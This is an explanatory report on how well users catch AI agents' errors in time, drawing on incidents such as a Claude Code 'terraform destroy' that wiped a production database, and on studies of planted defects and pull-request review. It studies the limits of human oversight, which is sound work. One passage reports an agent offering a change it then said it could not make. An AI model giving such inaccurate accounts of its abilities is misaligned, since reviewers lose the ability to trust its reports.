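# Whether users detect and correct AI agent mistakes in time

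## What it takes to catch an agent's mistake in time

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or clicking through websites, towards a goal that a person has set. Some of its mistakes can delete data or spend money before anyone has looked at them. Companies and lawmakers commonly respond by requiring human oversight, in which a person watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong. That person is usually the user, who also has their own task to finish. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users have almost none of the tools they need to oversee agents well.

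### One run, two errors

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources (databases, servers, networks) from a written description. Terraform compares the description with a state file, its record of what it has already built, to determine what to add or remove. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that he had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform's plan was to build everything from scratch.

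Grigorev expected the plan to list five or six new resources, but it listed about a hundred. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the incident, he explains that he had switched off the agent's permission checks, so the agent was already carrying out the plan while he puzzled over the number. By the time he stopped it, it had created some duplicate resources.

The serious damage happened during the clean-up. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and to leave the live platform alone. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev did not notice that the old state file, which described the live course platform, had replaced the new one. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which removes everything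 listed in the state file, because this would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. He saw the message, found it logical and let the command run. At about 11 p.m., an hour after he had started, the platform's database and servers were gone, along with the automatic backups he was counting on. AWS had a copy that he could not see, and took 24 hours to restore it.

Fortune (2026) attributed the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains the first error, which Grigorev caught within minutes. But the database would not have been lost without the swapped state file, which he had a separate chance to catch.

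### Before, during and after

A user can check an agent's work at three points. Before an action, the agent's software can show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse that action. During the run, the user can follow the trace, the on-screen record of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons, screenshots and summary. After the run, the user can review the trace or inspect the result directly, as Grigorev did when he refreshed the course website and it failed to load.

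Approval prompts suit actions that can't be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, and generally none for reversible ones, such as reading files or searching the web. It also advises closer scrutiny of actions that affect outside systems or are unlike anything the agent has done before. The great advantage of a prompt is that the agent waits for the user's answer. If Grigorev had left the prompts on, he could have thought about the hundred resources for as long as he liked, and there would have been no duplicates to clean up.

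It is much less clear that a prompt would have saved his database. He had read the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and agreed with it. He did not know that unpacking an archive, which looks harmless, had changed the state file some steps earlier. A prompt gives the user time to judge one action, but it does not necessarily show them the earlier event that made the action dangerous.

Prompts also take time, and people who see too many of them tend to approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that organisations have an incentive to oversee less if oversight becomes a bottleneck. It proposes that the agent's software pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and continue with the rest.

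Checking during the run is difficult because the agent does not wait for the user. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight becomes hard when agents work at superhuman speed and delegate parts of a task to other agents. Checking afterwards removes the time pressure, but it helps only if someone can still undo the error. In one case in the AI Incident Database, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, tried to move a user's files into a folder that did not exist. On Windows, such a command renames the file instead of moving it, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. This was a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure and is found only by deliberate checking. The user discovered it when he looked for the folder, and by then the overwritten files could not be recovered.

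### From looking to stopping

To correct an agent's error, a user has to look where it appears, notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and then stop the agent or repair the damage. Failing at any one of these steps leaves the error uncorrected.

Grigorev completed all of these steps with the first error. He noticed the long list and asked why it was so long. The agent's answer pointed to the missing record, and he cancelled the operation. With the second error, he failed at the first step because he was busy with the archive and did not see what the agent did with it. He later reasoned that if Terraform had created the duplicates, Terraform could remove them, which was sound for the situation he thought he was in.

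Understanding takes longer when the trace is hard to interpret, so designers care about legibility, or how quickly and confidently an observer can infer an agent's goal from what it has done or shown so far. The last two steps require more than understanding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what a person needs in order to act, including the authority to intervene, the skill to do it, and the willingness to take responsibility for it. For example, an employee may see that an agent is damaging a database but lack permission to cut off its access. The framework separately considers whether any useful intervention is available at that moment.

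All of this takes time, and the time is limited. The intervention window runs from the first moment an error could be seen to the moment after which nobody can prevent its effect or cheaply undo it. A correction succeeds only if

time to look + notice + understand + decide + act < intervention window.

Grigorev's second error could have been caught at any time between the old state file arriving in the working folder and the destroy command reaching the database. He does not say in his accounts how many minutes that was, though the whole episode took about an hour.

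Other mistakes leave far less time to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's account, from September 2026, of Claude Code deleting 48,218 live project files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the agent was clearing out a test copy of the project. The copy contained 614 folders that pointed to the live files, and the agent followed them. The loss was gradual but fast, averaging about 470 live files a second. If the developer had looked and then taken 30 seconds to stop the agent, about 14,000 files would have been deleted in that time.

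The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a similar condition in its 2007 guidance on what plant staff must do by hand during a fire. It counts an action as feasible if staff have enough time to diagnose the problem and carry out the response. It calls the action reliable only if they also have time to spare, because doors may be locked, equipment may stick, and some crews are slower than others. Similarly, a user who can only just stop an agent's error in a calm test will sometimes be too late on an ordinary working day.

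### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two rates measure how well a person checks an agent's work. The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that the person detects. The false alarm rate is the share of the agent's correct actions that the person flags as errors.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and 10 of them (1%) are bad. A user checking them flags 40% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. The user catches 4 errors, misses 6, and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 good actions. Only about one in 13 of the user's flags is a real error. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, finding the four errors takes about four and a half hours.

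Overall accuracy, the share of all actions that the person judges correctly, shows almost none of this. The table compares that user with two others who check the same 1,000 actions.

| Person checking | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good actions flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| 40% catch rate, 5% false alarms | 4 | 6 | about 50 | about 94% |
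| 90% catch rate, 5.5% false alarms | 9 | 1 | about 54 | about 94% |

The person who approves everything without reading has the highest accuracy. The other two have the same accuracy, although one misses six errors and the other misses one. Good actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so accuracy mostly measures how the person treats good actions. The catch rate is also misleading by itself, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging every action, so it has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate.

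A study may count an error as caught when the participant mentions it, when they refuse the action, or only when they repair the damage, and these definitions can give quite different figures for the same people. A count that ignored timing would credit Grigorev with a catch, because he noticed that his database was already gone.

### When the agent is faster than the reader

A user can only notice an error in a step they have read. Suppose an agent takes one action every 4 seconds and a person needs 10 seconds to read and judge it. In 10 minutes, the agent takes 150 steps and the person reviews 60. Reviewing the other 90 would take another 15 minutes, and if the agent is still running, it would add 225 more steps in that time.

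The delay matters as much as the backlog. A person who reads the steps in order falls about 6 seconds further behind with each one. By step 10 they are a minute behind, and from then on they cannot stop an error whose effect becomes permanent within a minute, however good their judgement is. At the end of the 10 minutes they are finishing step 60, which the agent took 6 minutes earlier.

Instead, they could keep up with the agent by reading only 60 of the 150 steps as they appear. If they choose at random, they have a 40% chance of reading any given bad step, so they can expect to catch at most 40% of the errors that show in a single step. If they recognise only half the errors they read, they will catch 20%. Choosing well would help a lot, but it requires some idea of which steps are risky, and the step that caused Grigorev's problem, unpacking an archive, may not have looked risky. Their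 other options are to make the agent wait, have software pick out the steps worth reading, or rely on a summary, which lets them catch only the errors that leave some sign in it.

### What was known before language models

Supervising automation was a known problem long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, an effect now called the vigilance decrement. She also noted that people cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster than they can and uses more information. Taking over was also difficult, because operators needed time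 to get a feel for what the process was doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone called in suddenly by an alarm cannot. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

Later researchers called the difficulty of taking over the "out-of-the-loop problem." Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, and then made the system fail. Participants who understood the situation less well were slower to decide what to do next. Based on the results, the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively taking in information, and the amount of control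 people kept made a large difference.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. It can lead people to miss a problem the system has not pointed out, or to go along with a bad proposal. Grigorev did both, first with the state file and then with the destroy command. It is less clear that automation bias explains his mistakes. He writes that he relied too much on the agent, but he also teaches Terraform. In the Rootly interview, he names overconfidence in his own Terraform skills as the problem he still has.

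## Programmers checking a coding agent with planted defects

Incidents like Grigorev's show how a user can miss an agent's error, but not how often users do, because nobody records the errors that users catch in time or never discover. Researchers who plant errors know where they are and can measure what share of them users catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work and observed 36 people using the agent to write short Python programs.

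The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without checking it closely. Some did this on purpose when a task mattered little or time was short. One stopped checking a tool's work after it had done well for a while. Another noticed the lapse only when an AI tool cited a nonexistent article. Several judged an agent's work by whether the result ran, and one rarely looked at what the agent was doing unless something wasn't working. Users who check this way can catch visible failures but miss silent defects, so the researchers included both in their experiment.

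### How the experiment worked

In each of six tasks, participants asked the agent to write one function, such as one to total members' bills or one to merge overlapping class bookings. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, and reopen the brief, which listed every requirement. The function had to pass the pre-merge checks, a set of hidden automatic tests, before they could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, so code could pass them and still break a requirement.

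The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks. In the remaining two it contained a blatant defect, such as a function that returned nothing, and a comment next to the failed checks pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had held up in broader testing, and then did a second round of three. The researchers varied the order of the tasks between participants.

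### What participants caught

Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, a catch rate of 39% if a catch means a repair. This excludes one case because the participant left no record of working on their last silent-defect task. The rate rose from 28% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51% in the second (18 of 35), and it varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Repaired | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean minutes |
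|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed status instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 | 7.9 |
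| Attendance | Leaves a member off the list for any second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 | 8.7 |

With a spread this wide, the 39% average for these six defects is a poor basis for predicting results on others. In the conflicts task, the only error was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than". To expose it, a participant had to try two classes where one ended at the exact minute the other began. Only one of the 12 repaired it, although they spent longer on that task than participants spent on billing.

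People who rated themselves better at Python repaired a larger share of their silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7% (2 of 12), intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1% (8 of 14), but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated multi-step work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the defects.

### Where checking broke down

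Dissanayake and colleagues went through each participant's messages, test inputs and edits to find out how far the checking got. This table shows the number of cases that reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (of 36) | Round 2 (of 35) | Total (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required ones | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| A check relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
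| Recognition of the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Repair | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Two more repairs, one in each round, came about without a check aimed at the task's particular risks, which brings the total to 28.

Almost everyone did some extra checking. The biggest drop came at the next stage, because many of these checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. The billing task shows why such checks often fail. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. It correctly returns $50 for a $50 charge, and still does when a cancelled $20 charge is added, so a sensible test of the cancellation rule finds nothing wrong. But for a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it returns $50 when the member owes nothing. To find the mistake, a participant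 had to think of checking refunds or notice it while reading the code.

In 6 of the 43 misses, participants ran no extra checks, and in 23 they ran only generic ones. In another 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In the last 9, participants had produced the evidence they needed, but five did not realise what the output meant, and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

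Users also learn very little when an agent checks its own work and approves it, because AI models are poor at this kind of review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished code that was sometimes wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

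Still, asking the AI sometimes helps a developer find a problem. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of security awareness among developers using AI assistants, covers 14 coding sessions. Only two participants caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One asked the AI whether any security concerns remained and learned of a denial-of-service risk they had not considered. The second saw without help that the code let any user edit anyone's profile. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that had unaddressed vulnerabilities.

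Outside the laboratory, too, some developers treat test results as guarantees that code is correct, as Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found when they interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Agents may also draw people's attention away from the code. For *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 students as they worked once with an agent and once with an assistant whose suggestions they applied themselves. Between prompts, the students read code about 30% of the time when using the agent and 62–73% of the time when using the assistant. With the agent, they looked at the running app instead. The researchers did not measure whether this made them miss more errors, but in a running app the conflicts defect, for example, would show only if someone happened to book two classes back to back.

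Participants in the defect experiment made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but they got better at recognising and repairing the defect. They may have learned from practice, but they had also just seen their first-round results. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Developers at work rarely find out so quickly which accepted changes were wrong, so the first-round rate of 28% may be closer to what an unprepared user would achieve on these tasks.

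### Confidence, time and eye movements

Participants were usually confident in their work whether or not it was right. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed after participants saw their results between rounds, going from 4.17 to 4.09. A team that rechecked only the solutions its developers said they were unsure about would have missed most of these defects.

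Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap must be the time needed to fix the bug and test the fix, so another five minutes would not necessarily have helped those who missed a defect. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement did not help distinguish the two outcomes.

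Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, to test whether sensors could detect careful checking as it happened. Across all participants, those who repaired the defect fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute. But the 16 people who had one success and one miss made more fixations per minute in the successful task. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish good checking from bad.

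*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as the work of an AI model. Reviewers' eyes rested longer on the labelled code, by up to 60% for more complex passages, but they scanned it no more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults they found, so it does not show whether the extra time helped.

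### After a visible failure

Several interviewees said that an obvious error had made them start paying attention. The experiment gave this some support. Participants repaired a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success may undo this.

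The evidence for this is weak. The 11 cases came from six participants, and the tasks differed so much in difficulty that a large gap could arise if one group happened to get easier tasks. The difference remained after adjusting for each task's average catch rate, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

The drop to 9% is also larger than fading alertness would explain. Participants repaired about 39% of the silent defects that came before the blatant one in the same round, so if extra alertness simply wore off, the catch rate should have fallen back to about that level. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually careless, which is a stronger claim than the researchers make, or much of the drop is due to chance. Across all the silent defects that followed a blatant one, whether or not another task came in between, participants did no better than on those that preceded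 it.

### Judging a single assertion

Reviewing a function takes effort, so some researchers have proposed giving people something smaller to check, such as an assertion. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. A model could write one describing what a function should return, and a programmer could review that line instead of the whole function. This works only if programmers can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

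*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion written by a language model. They had to decide whether the assertion correctly captured what the function did, assuming the function itself was correct. Half the assertions were correct.

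Participants caught only 49.0% of the incorrect assertions. They judged 73.9% of the correct ones rightly and wrongly flagged the other 26.1%. This is better than guessing, since tossing a coin would catch about as many errors but wrongly flag half of the correct assertions. It would still not help much in practice. If 10 assertions in 100 were wrong, these programmers would catch about 5 and wrongly flag about 23 correct ones, so only about one flag in six would point to a real error.

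The hardest case involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The incorrect assertion kept repeated elements from the first list, so it would have accepted [1, 1] and rejected [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. As with the billing defect, an ordinary example doesn't expose the error, so the reader has to think of an input with a repeated element.

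Participants rated their confidence at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Those who rightly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. They didn't have to fix any bugs, so none of the extra time went into repairs, as some of it must have in the defect experiment. Some of it may still have gone into confirming an error rather than finding it. In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging assertions, and those who looked for a counterexample usually did so to confirm a suspicion they already had.

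The experiment was originally designed to test whether plain-English comments help. Overall they did not, even when they described the assertion exactly. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions seem to have done some harm, because participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments and more confident than with no comment. A coding agent that explains its work in the trace may therefore make users feel better informed without making them better at spotting errors.

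Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice with assertions improved accuracy, whereas the defect experiment found a gap between beginners and advanced programmers. Kaufman and colleagues had the larger sample, but the tasks also differed. Judging an assertion is mostly logic, while finding and repairing a defect in a function also requires writing working Python.

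The researchers did not expect the difference between correct and incorrect assertions, and analysed it after seeing the early data. The assertions also came from models that are now several generations old. Newer models would probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but the remaining errors might not be easier to see.

### Errors nobody planted

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar confidence gap without planting errors. This matters because planted errors might be unusually well hidden, which could itself produce the gap. In their study, 72 people wrote a Python function with ChatGPT, along with at least five tests of their own. Once the code passed those tests, participants predicted how it would do on 33 hidden tests.

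A third of the participants used ChatGPT without first writing a specification. Their code failed about 22 of the 33 hidden tests on average, and they overestimated its pass rate by about 23 percentage points. Another third first had to write down the constraints, the edge cases and the things the function must never do. Their code failed about 11 tests on average, and they underestimated its pass rate by about 22 points. Writing these down turned overconfidence into caution but did not make the estimates more accurate. It also made participants list the situations in which code might fail, which many participants in the defect experiment did not do.

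Some of the overconfidence may have come from the tests. They included plausible rules that the task description did not state, so a participant could write code that did everything the description asked and still fail. Real projects have unstated rules too, but missing one is a different mistake from overlooking a refund rule written in the brief.

It is hard to say how far the 39% catch rate carries over to real work, because the experiment differed from real work in ways that could have lowered or raised the rate. Participants had little to lose, and one said they would have checked more carefully if the task had been serious. But they also met errors far more often than a developer would, with a silent defect in a third of the tasks and a blatant one in another third. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, which gave agents chains of 20 requests based on the histories of real software projects,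 the failure rate was 3–6% per request. People who find errors that rarely have less reason to keep looking, and the vigilance decrement may make them worse at noticing the next one.

Agents working on real projects can also make errors that are impossible in a one-function task. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request. A developer could miss this even after reading the new function line by line and testing every requirement in the brief. The next request would then start from a broken project, and in Cuadron and Gupta's tests such requests failed about twice as often as those that started from a working one.

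## How people review agents' pull requests

Participants in the planted-defect experiment checked one short function at a time. On a shared project, developers usually review each other's work, and an agent's, through pull requests, which are proposals to change the project's code. Reviewers read the diff, which shows the lines the proposal adds and removes, and can comment, ask for changes or approve. Merging the pull request adds its changes to the project.

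Public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub keep a record of their pull requests and reviews. The main collection for studying agents is AIDev, which covers OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them were much weaker than today's.

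### Who reviews them

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests in this subset. Much of the low review rate comes from the projects agents work in. In repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind.

| | All agent pull requests | Agent, shared repositories | Human, shared repositories |
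|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| A person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Share of people's comments that steer an agent | 28% | 26% | 2% |
| Share of people's comments classed as evaluative | 65% | 66% | 94% |

Duma and colleagues used text-matching rules to separate evaluative comments from other activity. One set of rules identified instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, and another identified commands to ordinary automation, such as restarting the tests. The researchers counted everything else as evaluative, including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The rules matched human labels on 96.5% of 800 sampled comments, but this definition of evaluation is clearly broad.

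In the shared repositories, among pull requests that a person helped review, those written by agents had about 1.4 evaluative comments from people and those written by humans had 2.4. Part of this gap comes from the classification rules. When a reviewer finds a bug and tells Copilot to fix it, the comment counts as steering, even though the reviewer has evaluated the code. With steering comments included, the figures are 2.0 and 2.4.

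Review habits also changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed another collection of repositories for longer. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human pull request level of about 14% in early 2026. It is harder to establish whether the reviewers were independent. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it could count as a reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author.

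### More approvals, fewer comments

More people can review agents' code without each of them reading it carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

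In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to agents' code and inspected it less. They argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents for good reason, they would have approved more of the agents' pull requests but inspected them just as carefully.

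Better code would also produce fewer comments, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against steady improvement in the agents. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and some had only ten reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

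### More rounds of discussion

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared review conversations attached to particular blocks of changed code in 300 projects. In 116,874 of them, a person reviewed human-written code, and in 6,519, a person reviewed an agent's. The conversations about agents' code had 11.8% more comments on average. Those about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The longer discussions could mean that reviewers check agents' code more closely or that it has more wrong with it.

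The extra comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers checked more closely or that the code was worse, because the count includes the agent's own replies. Two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued with a reply from an AI agent, while almost none of those about human code did. Some of the discussion also has little to do with checking the code. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it could not create one. The reviewer asked to be told about such limits before the agent made an offer.

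Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the code changed in response. After the first round of human comments, 47.6% of conversations about human code ended with a related change, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. Most of the conversations about agents' code had not ended yet, however. Of the third that did end at that point, about half led to a change, much as for human code, so the gap does not necessarily mean that reviewers' comments on agents' code achieved much less.

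Changes are an imperfect measure of a review's success. Zhong and colleagues counted a change only if the project merged the pull request and kept the change, so a reviewer who found a serious bug and rejected the pull request would count as having achieved nothing.

### What turned up after merging

If developers have to fix a change soon after merging it, reviewers probably missed something. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from the AIDev dataset for 30 days, looking for later bug fixes that edited the same files. They then used an AI model to judge whether each fix corrected the earlier change. In a human recheck, 90% of the fixes the model had identified did correct the earlier change.

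Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of human ones (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' changes therefore fairly clearly needed fixes more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The agent that made the change also opened 69.6% of the fixes, though a person may have spotted the problem and asked for the repair.

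*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found a different pattern in reverts, where developers undo a change. Within 90 days of merging, 11.5% of human pull requests showed signs of a revert, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents did not differ clearly from humans. Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents, but it had the highest rate of later fixes of the five in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study.

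Kraishan's measure is the rougher of the two. It counts any later commit (a saved set of changes) that has a revert-style message and touches the pull request's most-changed file, so it can include commits that undo someone else's work. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests came from repositories with no human pull requests to compare them with. Duma and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of repositories can matter.

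*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) compared a security scanner's warnings with projects' decisions to accept or reject agents' pull requests. The scanner, Semgrep, searches code for risky patterns, and it found new ones in 104 of 675 security-related pull requests. Of the pull requests they had decided on, projects rejected flagged ones about as often (36%, 29 of 80) as unflagged ones (39%, 190 of 493).

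Projects rejected 36% of pull requests with scanner warnings and 39% of those without. These rates don't show that reviewers spot flaws no better than chance, because scanners also flag harmless code and projects often reject pull requests for other reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. According to earlier research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

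Projects seem warier of security changes in general. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Santos, 2026) found that projects took longer to review agents' security-related pull requests than agents' other pull requests, and merged fewer of them. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' "silent" pull requests, those without discussion, and found that their effect on known vulnerabilities did not influence acceptance. However, 98.53% of them caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, so reviewers seldom had such an effect to consider.

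Some errors go uncorrected for weeks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that AI tools had introduced into 6,299 repositories and found that 22.7% of these problems were still in the latest version. Most were untidy code, such as unused variables, but some could crash a program. In Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool, Devin wrote a function that used a variable called `cache` without defining it. The function would fail whenever someone ran it, and the error was fixed after 42 days. A similar error from Copilot lasted three weeks in Intel's camera library librealsense. The study tracked commits whether or not anyone had reviewed them, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors.

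### Why there is no catch rate

Unlike in the planted-defect experiment, nobody knows how many errors these pull requests contained, so the number of later fixes doesn't show what share of errors reviewers caught. Suppose developers merge 1,000 agent pull requests and later have to fix 45 of them, about the rate Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found in their full agent sample. Reviewers would have caught 10% of the known errors if they had stopped 5 others before the merge, and 90% if they had stopped 405.

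Counting reviewers' requests for changes would not settle the question, since a request may concern a bug or just a preferred variable name. The 45 also leaves out errors that nobody has found and those fixed after the 30 days, as Firecrawl's would have been. *Will It Survive?* (2026) points out that developers also change working code to add features, so counting every later edit would overcount errors.

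The comparison between agents and humans also leaves the cause unclear. Agents' changes might need more fixes because agents make more errors, because reviewers miss a larger share of those errors, or because people fix them more readily when they can ask the agent to do it.

Some checking also goes unrecorded. A developer may read the diff in their own editor, try out the program, discuss it with a colleague in a chat and then merge without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed. But an approval doesn't prove that anyone read the code, and some developers consider passing tests sufficient.

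The amount of recorded review also doesn't measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among agent pull requests in the same repository, those with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a later fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. This is probably because difficult changes need more discussion and more attempts, and still end up with more errors.

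### Large changes and overloaded reviewers

The idea that reviewers find fewer defects when they have too much to read long predates coding agents. Michael Fagan published a method for formally inspecting code in 1976, and Agarwal and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2022 on how a change's size, spread and presentation affect reviewers' workload and the defects they find. The pull-request studies do not test this idea on agents' code. They record how long a pull request stayed open, but not how long anyone spent reading it or how many defects it contained.

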